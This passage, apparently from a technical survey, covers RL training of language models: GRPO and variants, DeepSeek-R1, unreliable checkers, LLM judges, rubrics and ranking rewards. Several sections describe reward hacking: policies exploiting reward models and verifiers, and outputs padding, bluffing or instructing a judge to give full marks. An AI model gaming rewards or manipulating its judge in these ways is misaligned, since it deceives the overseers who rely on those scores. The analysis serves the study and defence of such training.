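This is never negative, and its average over tokens drawn from the policy is the KL divergence. The penalty is 0.19β for a token whose probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.31β for one whose probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. PPO would have given the second token a bonus.

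DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model rather than a verifiable reward. The reward model scored 64 outputs per question, and a 7-billion-parameter language model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO suits reward models because they also learn by comparing outputs for the same question. Lambert adds that GRPO saves memory by not using a value network but often needs many more outputs per prompt.

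Dropping the value network does little harm when solutions are long. A model may revise its early steps later in a long solution, so those steps are a poor basis for predicting the final reward. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ = 0.95, but nearly as well at λ = 1, where it relies least on the value network's predictions.

### Corrections to GRPO

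Both of GRPO's divisions distort the plain policy gradient. Because GRPO averages over an output's tokens, each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. For large groups, this amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the accuracy p, so an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes both divisions.

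RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses the mean reward of the other outputs as each output's baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67.

These choices may matter less in practice than in theory. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with each of six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO but not Dr. GRPO. On held-out problems of the kind used in training, RLOO did best and GRPO worst, but their accuracy differed by only 1.3 percentage points.

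### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known demonstration of verifiable rewards is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. It prompted the model only to write its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for using the tags. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program ran the output on test cases.

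Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The maximum output length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift but, unlike the penalty in InstructGPT's training, did not keep it close to the original model.

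The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American competition for secondary school students, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its outputs grew steadily longer. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent, although the researchers did not directly reward their use. The word "wait" became common only after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the new limit may explain part of that change.

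The pretraining data could have inflated these scores. The data ran to July 2024, after the AIME 2024 competition, and included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but it acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. A stronger check is R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics competition held after the data's cutoff.

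DeepSeek's researchers gave two reasons for not using a learned reward model for reasoning. They had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model would have required more computation and complicated the process. They demonstrated the exploitation with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising during training while the policy's results in programming contests got worse. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern of over-optimisation.

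But rewarding correct answers didn't give R1-Zero every quality users wanted. Its writing mixed languages and was hard to read, and it had a win rate of only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general requests. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added supervised examples and a final stage of reinforcement that mixed verifiable rewards with learned ones. It used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked the model learning to exploit their flaws. The final stage raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6%, but AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

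Answer keys worked for only some tasks. DeepSeek left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics training questions because they are hard to verify. It also considered a reliable reward for writing hard to construct, so it relied on supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### The same key as a text and as a reward

A developer who has the question 17 × 24 and the key 408 could use supervised fine-tuning instead. Training on the key alone makes 408 more likely immediately after the question, so the model learns to answer without any working. Training on a worked solution makes one particular route more likely, such as 340 + 68. A reward for reaching 408 leaves the route open. If z is the working and a* the correct answer, the policy's accuracy is

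Σ π(z | x) π(a* | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible working. Reinforcement raises this total. A solution that computes 240 + 168 earns as much as one that computes 340 + 68, and so does one that makes a mistake, notices it and starts again. Someone writing a model solution would leave the mistake out. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning partly for this reason, since human solutions often omit the checking and reflection that a model may need.

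The supervised examples for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that imitation becomes much more useful once reinforcement learning has found good solutions to imitate. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style. Fine-tuning the original base model on a few thousand of these examples raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 59.0%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

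The freedom also means that nobody checks the reasoning. A solution with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward, as does a lucky guess. In the toy example of the Australian capital, a checker that looks for "Canberra" gives the full reward to "Canberra, founded in 1788", because the answer key doesn't include a date. A person comparing the two answers could have noticed the wrong date.

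### When the checker makes mistakes

Formulas are harder to check than simpler answers because the same formula can be written in many ways. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) give an example in which math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, failed to match −4in with the equivalent −4ni when the i was typeset differently in each. The researchers, from Meta, Carnegie Mellon University and UCLA, built the Principia Collection, a set of about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions.

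They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and three different checkers: math-verify; general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to check answers; and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general-purpose model. Each checker only had to decide whether the output's answer matched the key. For comparison, they repeated the experiment on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems whose answers are mostly numbers. The averages cover tests with formulas, multiple-choice questions and numerical answers.

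| Checker | Average after DeepScaleR | Average after Principia | AIME 2024 after Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.31 | 13.31 | 12.50 |
| math-verify | 28.67 | 16.30 | 5.52 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 | 22.71 |

The choice of checker hardly mattered when the answers were numbers. When they were formulas, training with the rule-based checker missed most of the possible gain, and training with the small model checker left the policy worse than before. The researchers also tested the checkers against human verdicts on 168 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. General-verifier was right 82.7% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 95.2% and math-verify only 6.0%. The last figure understates math-verify's overall accuracy, because the test excluded every answer on which it agreed with o3.

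It is surprising that a checker with 83% accuracy on hard cases did more damage than the rule-based one. Suppose a checker accepts a random share f of wrong outputs and rejects a random share g of correct ones. The policy's mean reward is then

f + (1 − f − g) × accuracy

With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the gradient is 70% of its proper size but points in the same direction. Such errors slow learning but don't easily explain a fall from 13.31 to 9.54. More likely, general-verifier consistently accepts certain kinds of wrong answer, and the policy learned to produce them. In the human test, general-verifier accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected correct ones. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't examine whether this explanation is correct.

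Policies also differ in whether they find such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable checkers, notes that a model can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers it. In one case the survey cites, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a checker even after researchers primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A checker that works well for one policy may therefore fail with a more capable one.

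GPT-OSS-120B also produced the Principia answer keys. It solved each problem eight times, and the researchers kept a problem only if at least five answers agreed. The strongest checker may have done well partly because it shared the keys' notation and mistakes. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the differences were just as large on AIME, where the answers are ordinary numbers from a human competition.

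The form of the answer key also mattered. For problems on the same subjects, with similar training, the average was 31.80 when the answers were formulas, 31.19 when they were numbers and 25.15 when they were multiple-choice options. Training on multiple choice gave worse results even on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 29.3% after training on multiple choice and 43.5% after training on numbers. A model that guesses among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time, and it can also work backwards from the options, so multiple-choice keys may reward many outputs that contain no sound derivation.

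### Does the training create ability?

R1-Zero's scores seemed to show that a model had discovered new ways to reason. Yue and colleagues tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even with many attempts.

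The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem (k = 1), but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. This happened on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

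Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves given many attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 50 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

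Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem 12% of the time with 128 attempts and 64% of the time with 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Among the AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, five of the six clear cases had at least one sound derivation. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

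The researchers also looked for simpler explanations of the narrowing. Training makes outputs less varied, but raising the sampling randomness until the trained model's outputs were as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap. Using 32 outputs per question instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy near a model with broader coverage.

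By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k tested. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never write by itself.

Several papers dispute the conclusion or try to overcome the limit. *ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement expands what a model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, an ordered sequence of tasks. A curriculum could plausibly help, because practice on easier problems can make the first success on a harder one more likely. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) has models exchange outputs so each can learn from solutions it didn't generate.

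Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer or larger training runs would let the trained model overtake the base model, and they attribute the limit to current methods, not to reinforcement learning in general. The dispute is also partly about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone without an answer key, who can't tell which attempt is correct. If training raises that rate to 80%, the model can answer the question in any ordinary sense, even if the base model could already produce each step of the solution. The pass@k results are good evidence that the runs tested mostly made existing solutions more likely, and that some rare solutions were lost.

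### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not always need to be accurate. Researchers tested an extreme case by assigning rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

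Under the plain policy gradient, coin-toss rewards should produce no gain. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong outputs and rejects half of the correct ones, so f + g = 1, the mean reward doesn't depend on accuracy, and the average update is zero. Something other than the reward must therefore have improved the policy, and the survey describes three competing explanations.

The first explanation is that clipping tends to make likely tokens likelier, even when rewards are random. If a token has probability 0.9 and ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to push its probability below 0.72 or above 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, only the lower limit can take effect. Clipping therefore restricts downward updates to likely tokens more than upward ones. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well for it, so strengthening its habits could raise its score. *Exploration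 vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are, and doesn't exploit any information in the rewards.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Some researchers instead attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because they calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains with models other than Qwen. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

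*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt and the starting model both matter. In its experiments, an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In another test, two starting models trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The paper suggests that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce. It proposes random-reward training as a way to measure how much a model can improve without any feedback on correctness. Such training can also serve as a control for a new reward or algorithm, because a gain that random rewards can match is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

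## 2025–2026: Language models as judges where there is no answer key

An answer key can't settle whether a letter of apology has the right tone, and people can't read the millions of outputs that a policy writes in a long training run. InstructGPT's developers dealt with this by training a reward model on people's choices. A language model can also do the judging. In 2022, *Constitutional AI* used a model instead of crowdworkers to choose the less harmful of two responses, guided by a short list of principles. Training on such judgements became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

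Unlike an ordinary reward model, a language model acting as a judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, for example by redoing a calculation. According to *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), developers first obtained this reasoning by prompting, then improved it by fine-tuning and DPO. *J1* uses reinforcement learning to improve it.

### How a judge learns to judge

A program can check a judge's verdict against a label that records which answer is better. The label serves as the judge's answer key, even when the original request, such as one for a poem, has none. A developer can therefore train a judge with GRPO in the same way as they would train a model to solve mathematics problems.

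Whitehouse and colleagues generated their labels without human choices. For 5,000 problems from MATH, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a model altered each request slightly and answered the altered version, and this answer became the worse one of the pair. The judge earns a reward of 1 if it picks the better answer in both orders, and 0 otherwise. Another version reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It learns from the same pairs, earning 1 when it gives the better answer the higher score.

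The table shows how often judges picked the right answer when one of two was objectively correct, and how often they picked the answer people had preferred.

| Judge | Correct answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, before training | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| The same, after training | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, before training | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| The same, after training | 72.9% | 66.3% |
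| Bradley–Terry reward model, 27 billion parameters | 66.7% | 68.3% |

Training made the larger judge much better at picking correct answers but hardly changed how often it agreed with people. A Bradley–Terry reward model less than half its size agreed with people more often, after training on about ten times as many pairs. This may be because the manufactured labels identify which answer is wrong or off the point, but not which of two sound answers people prefer.

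Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, trained smaller judges, mostly on human choices, and found that GRPO produced judges substantially worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models. Their own method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge writes a critique of one answer, and the program then asks "Is this response good?" and reads off the probability of "Yes". If this probability averages p_w over several critiques of the answer people chose, and p_l over critiques of the one they rejected, the predicted chance of the human choice is

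p_w / (p_w + p_l)

Training raises the logarithm of this prediction, which produces two weights. The first is the probability the judge currently gives to the wrong verdict, so the pairs it misjudges count most. The second is each critique's share of the total probability of "Yes". Suppose four critiques of the chosen answer lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and subtracting the average share of 0.25 gives advantages of +0.20, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. The judge therefore learns to write critiques that lead it to approve of the answer people chose. The signs reverse for the rejected answer.

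With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this method was 70.5% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, against 69.2% for a Bradley–Terry model, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 test pairs. On pairs of mathematics solutions, it was 81.6% accurate, against 77.2%. Without the first weight, the method's accuracy fell to 59.1% on the Anthropic comparisons and 62.1% on mathematics. As with the larger judge in *J1*, written reasoning helped most on tasks that required working through a problem.

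### What a small policy learned from different judges

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether a policy learns more from a judge that reasons. They call their method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that already had extensive training in mathematics. They trained it on 3,000 problems, and it wrote eight solutions to each. A rule-based checker can't reliably verify the answers to these problems, which are mostly complicated formulas.

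To train the strongest judge, the researchers had the policy write 16 solutions to each problem in another set, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each solution correct or incorrect. They then used the J1 method to train Qwen3-32B to reproduce these marks from 18,774 examples. The table shows the policy's accuracy after training with each source of reward. The mathematics column is an average over five competitions.

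| Source of the reward | Answer key | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Athene reward model, 8 billion | No | 29.8% | 13.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion | No | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath reward model, 7 billion | No | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | No | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | No | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | No | 41.9% | 16.5% |
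| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | No | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 43.4% | 18.8% |
| math-verify, a rule-based checker | Yes | 35.7% | 16.0% |
| general-verifier, a small model checker | Yes | 37.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | Yes | 40.7% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | Yes | 41.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 43.2% | 19.4% |

These tests have known answers, so the policy can't have gained just by learning what its judge scores highly. The reward models barely improved the policy's mathematics, and one of them made the policy much worse. They were smaller than the best judges, but size doesn't explain the difference, since the policy gained more from being judged by a copy of itself than from any of the reward models, which were larger than that copy. The Llama judge shows that being a general language model wasn't enough to make a good judge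 either.

The trained judge worked as well without the answer key as with it, even though the key made it about 10 percentage points more accurate on held-out solutions. Random errors in a reward mostly slow learning down, which helps explain this result. "No answer key" describes only the policy's training, because the judge had already learned from GPT-OSS-120B's marks.

When the practice problems had answers that math-verify can check, training with math-verify worked nearly as well as training with the judges. The policy reached 39.6% with math-verify, 40.9% with the trained judge and the answer key, and 41.2% with the trained judge alone. The judge helped mainly by making the harder problems usable, and the policy learned more from them.

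Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be more capable than the policy. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own solutions, its accuracy as a judge barely changed, and the policy's mathematics score fell from 38.8% to 37.8%. The same training made Qwen3-32B about 10 percentage points more accurate. But a judge no stronger than the policy, with no training in judging, still raised the policy's score by 3.6 points, so a stronger judge seems necessary only for the larger gains.

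The judge also needed training on the policy's own solutions. When Qwen3-32B was trained instead on marked solutions by Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, the policy reached only 41.1% or 40.4% respectively, slightly below the 41.9% it reached with the untrained Qwen3-32B as judge. Yet each trained judge had improved on held-out solutions of the kind it was trained on. A judge's score on a fixed benchmark is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a particular policy will learn from it. Differences of a point or two in these averages are uncertain because the competitions are small, with 30 problems in each year's AIME.

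For open-ended requests, the researchers used 1,000 WildChat prompts, with the untrained Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. It scored the policy's answers in pairs, which worked better than scoring them one at a time. The table shows win rates on two tests of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o, and Arena-Hard 2.0, judged by GPT-4.1.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
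|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Athene reward model | 38.0% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Skywork reward model | 43.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

The judge had a clear lead only on the hard prompts. In creative writing, it was about level with Athene, the reward model that had badly hurt results in mathematics. When the policy answered without first writing out its reasoning, the judge led on all three tests. Nobody trained the judge for these tasks, so the evidence for trained judges in RLLM comes entirely from problems that have correct answers.

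### Rubrics as rewards

When a prompt asks a judge only for a mark out of ten, the judge's own habits determine what counts. A rubric states this in advance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The writer model saw a reference answer, and its instructions asked for criteria that cover both content and common errors, reflect their importance, and make sense in isolation. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If c_j is 1 when the output meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

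r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

With a single criterion, "matches the known answer", this is the reward from an answer key.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer puts his bicarbonate deficit at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer X applies the formula correctly to the patient's data and recommends the full 780 mEq at once. Answer Y recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

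| Criterion | Weight | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the figures call for cautious treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
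| Doesn't give the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 5.3, so X earns 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 and Y earns 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. Unlike a doctor's bare choice of Y, the rubric shows why Y scored higher and that both answers are incomplete.

The example also shows what can go wrong. Correct arithmetic partly makes up for dangerous advice, and GRPO will make X more likely if the other answers in the group average less than 0.32. A doctor with good reasons for a different dose would lose an essential mark. An invented fact doesn't lower the reward if no criterion covers it, and two answers that meet the same criteria get the same reward even if one is much clearer. The criteria for a poem may leave out the qualities that matter most.

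Gunjal and colleagues also tried a less rigid method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, with the categories but no numbers, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up separate marks. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, than a policy trained on ratings without a rubric. On the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the relative gain was 7%.

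| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain rating and the best rubric. A rubric without a reference answer did about as well as a rating with one. The weights may add little, because in another test the score was 37.2% with the complete rubrics and 38.8% without the category labels. In the main experiments GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so if the policy had learned to exploit this judge, its HealthBench score would have risen too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but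 less open to this objection.

Rubrics can also be used alongside an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematics that checking only the final answer would miss. In another study it covers, training on both checkable problems and open-ended questions graded with rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

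### A reference answer as evidence

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave the reference answer directly to a judge that compares two outputs. Their prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that goes beyond it. Across 11 open models and five sets of human judgements, average accuracy was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o. With two older prompts that included the reference but gave less guidance on using it, accuracy was only 74.0% and 74.8%. Weaker judges gained the most. The smallest Mistral model's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

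DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 requests for about $40 in total. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. It then wrote five answers of its own to each request and compared all ten pairs itself, with the reference answer in view. Finally, it was trained with DPO on the best and worst of the five. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the training pairs.

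| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 27.1% |
| Imitating the references | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| Then DPO, ranking answers by word overlap with the reference | 56.4% | 52.1% |
| Then DPO, the model's own judgements without references | 67.5% | 53.8% |
| Then DPO, the model's own judgements with references | 73.1% | 58.7% |
| Then DPO, a trained reward model | 73.9% | 58.6% |

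The same reference text helped much more when a judge used it as evidence than when outputs were scored by their word overlap with it. Imitation still provided a large part of the improvement, and comparisons without references provided most of the rest. Shi and colleagues also found that references helped a Qwen model less with creative tasks than with programming and mathematics, as one would expect if a good poem can differ from the reference in every line. Weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini, raised the Arena-Hard result from 41.7% to 58.3% but the AlpacaEval result only from 42.6% to 44.4%, so the benefit depends heavily on the test.

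### Ratings, comparisons and rubrics under one judge

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two 8-billion-parameter policies on 7,500 WildChat prompts with three kinds of reward. For each kind, Qwen3-235B either rated an answer from 1 to 10, decided whether it beat one by GPT-4o, or rated it on the same scale using a rubric for that prompt. GPT-4o then judged the results. The averages cover six measures from five benchmarks, including the two shown.

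| Policy and reward | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 31.8 | 54.0 | 24.3 |
| Plain rating | 35.0 | 64.1 | 35.8 |
| Comparison | 43.2 | 63.0 | 39.9 |
| Rubric | 36.1 | 68.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 52.6 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Plain rating | 61.1 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Comparison | 68.3 | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| Rubric | 68.9 | 69.2 | 67.1 |

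On average, comparisons and rubrics performed almost equally well, and both did better than plain ratings. Comparisons came last in creative writing for both policies, although one might expect them to help most there. The test format may partly explain this, since the creative-writing benchmark scores each text while AlpacaEval compares two. Each output was also compared with one fixed answer for a reward of 0 or 1, so two outputs that both lost got the same reward. These results therefore don't show how well comparisons among the policy's own outputs would have worked.

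All three rewards reduce the judge's reasoning to a number. GOLF, a method proposed by Huang and colleagues, also uses the judge's written criticism. When every answer in a group fails, so that GRPO would learn nothing, GOLF gives the policy its failed answers and the judge's criticisms, prompts it to write new versions, and adds a successful one to the group. This raised the average score for Qwen3-8B to 69.3.

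### How policies exploit judges

Shi and colleagues note that language models used as judges are known to be swayed by the order of the answers and to favour long ones. Padding an answer can therefore raise its rating, as it does with ordinary reward models.

A judge that reads for meaning can also take an output's claims at face value. If a criterion requires the answer to consider the risk of overcorrection, a claim to have "carefully weighed all risks" may be enough to satisfy it. In an extreme case, the output could instruct the judge to award full marks. Rubrics make it harder to earn a high score through a vague good impression, but a model can still learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer. For example, it can mention all seven points in a list without giving usable advice.

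A reference answer or an answer key makes such bluffing harder because the judge can check claims against it. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, an answer key raised the untrained Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge by 16 percentage points. Training the judge on the policy's outputs also helps it recognise that policy's errors. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their judge only once, on outputs from the initial policy. A longer run would probably need new examples as the policy changes, just as learned reward models need fresh comparisons.

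The developer can also mix in rewards that a program can check, or limit the number of steps that rely on a judge, as DeepSeek did with its preference rewards for R1. To detect exploitation, the developer can have a different model judge the outputs, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o in their tests. But both models may give higher scores to long or confidently phrased outputs, so people still need to read some of the outputs, especially those with the highest scores.

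## 2025–2026: Ranking a model's own outputs against each other

Suppose a policy writes four good essays for one prompt, and a judge rates each 8 out of 10. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so all four advantages are zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, even if a careful reader would clearly prefer one of the essays.

A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it consistently. If the scores are 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the lowest-scoring essay gets an advantage of −1.41 and the highest gets +1.41. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages. If the judge's score for one essay shifts by 0.01 from one reading to the next, the update from the first set of scores is mostly noise.

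Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call this "discriminative collapse". They argue that it gets worse during training because an improving policy writes outputs that are all good in much the same way. They scored the outputs for one query repeatedly. The scores clustered around 0.8 to 0.9, and repeated scores of the same output varied about as much as scores of different outputs. This shows that the problem can occur, but one query isn't enough to tell how common it is.

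The proposed remedy is to have the judge compare the outputs in a group and to reward each one according to its rank. Several methods from 2025 had used similar comparisons. Pairwise-RL, from *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, used them in both the reward model and a version of PPO. Writing-Zero compared each text with a randomly chosen reference, and Pref-GRPO, a method for image generators, compared every pair in a group. Aggarwal and colleagues had also got better results from a judge that scored answers in pairs than from one that scored them one at a time.

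### From an order to an update

Suppose the judge prefers output A to B, C and D, prefers B to C and D, and prefers C to D. Each output's reward is its win rate, the share of its three comparisons that it wins.

| Output | Win rate | Advantage (win rate minus group mean) | Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| B | 2/3 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
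| D | 0 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The optimiser then uses these advantages in the usual GRPO update.

Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so the group's mean win rate is always one half, whether its outputs are all dreadful or all excellent. The average training reward, which normally rises as a policy improves, therefore stays flat throughout the run, and a developer needs an outside measure of progress, such as a benchmark or comparisons with a frozen opponent. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tournament-GRPO* that the reward curve from their tournaments does not show whether training has converged, and they rely on a separate evaluation instead.

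Ranking also fixes the spread of the rewards. Whenever the judge puts four outputs in a clear order, they get the advantages in the table, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues argue that GRPO amplifies the judge's noise by dividing by the standard deviation, but a forced ranking amplifies it in the same way. Ranking therefore works as a remedy only if a direct comparison is more reliable than the difference between two separate scores. Shah and colleagues found that it was for people doing small online tasks, but a language model acting as a judge has some weaknesses of its own.

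### Position bias

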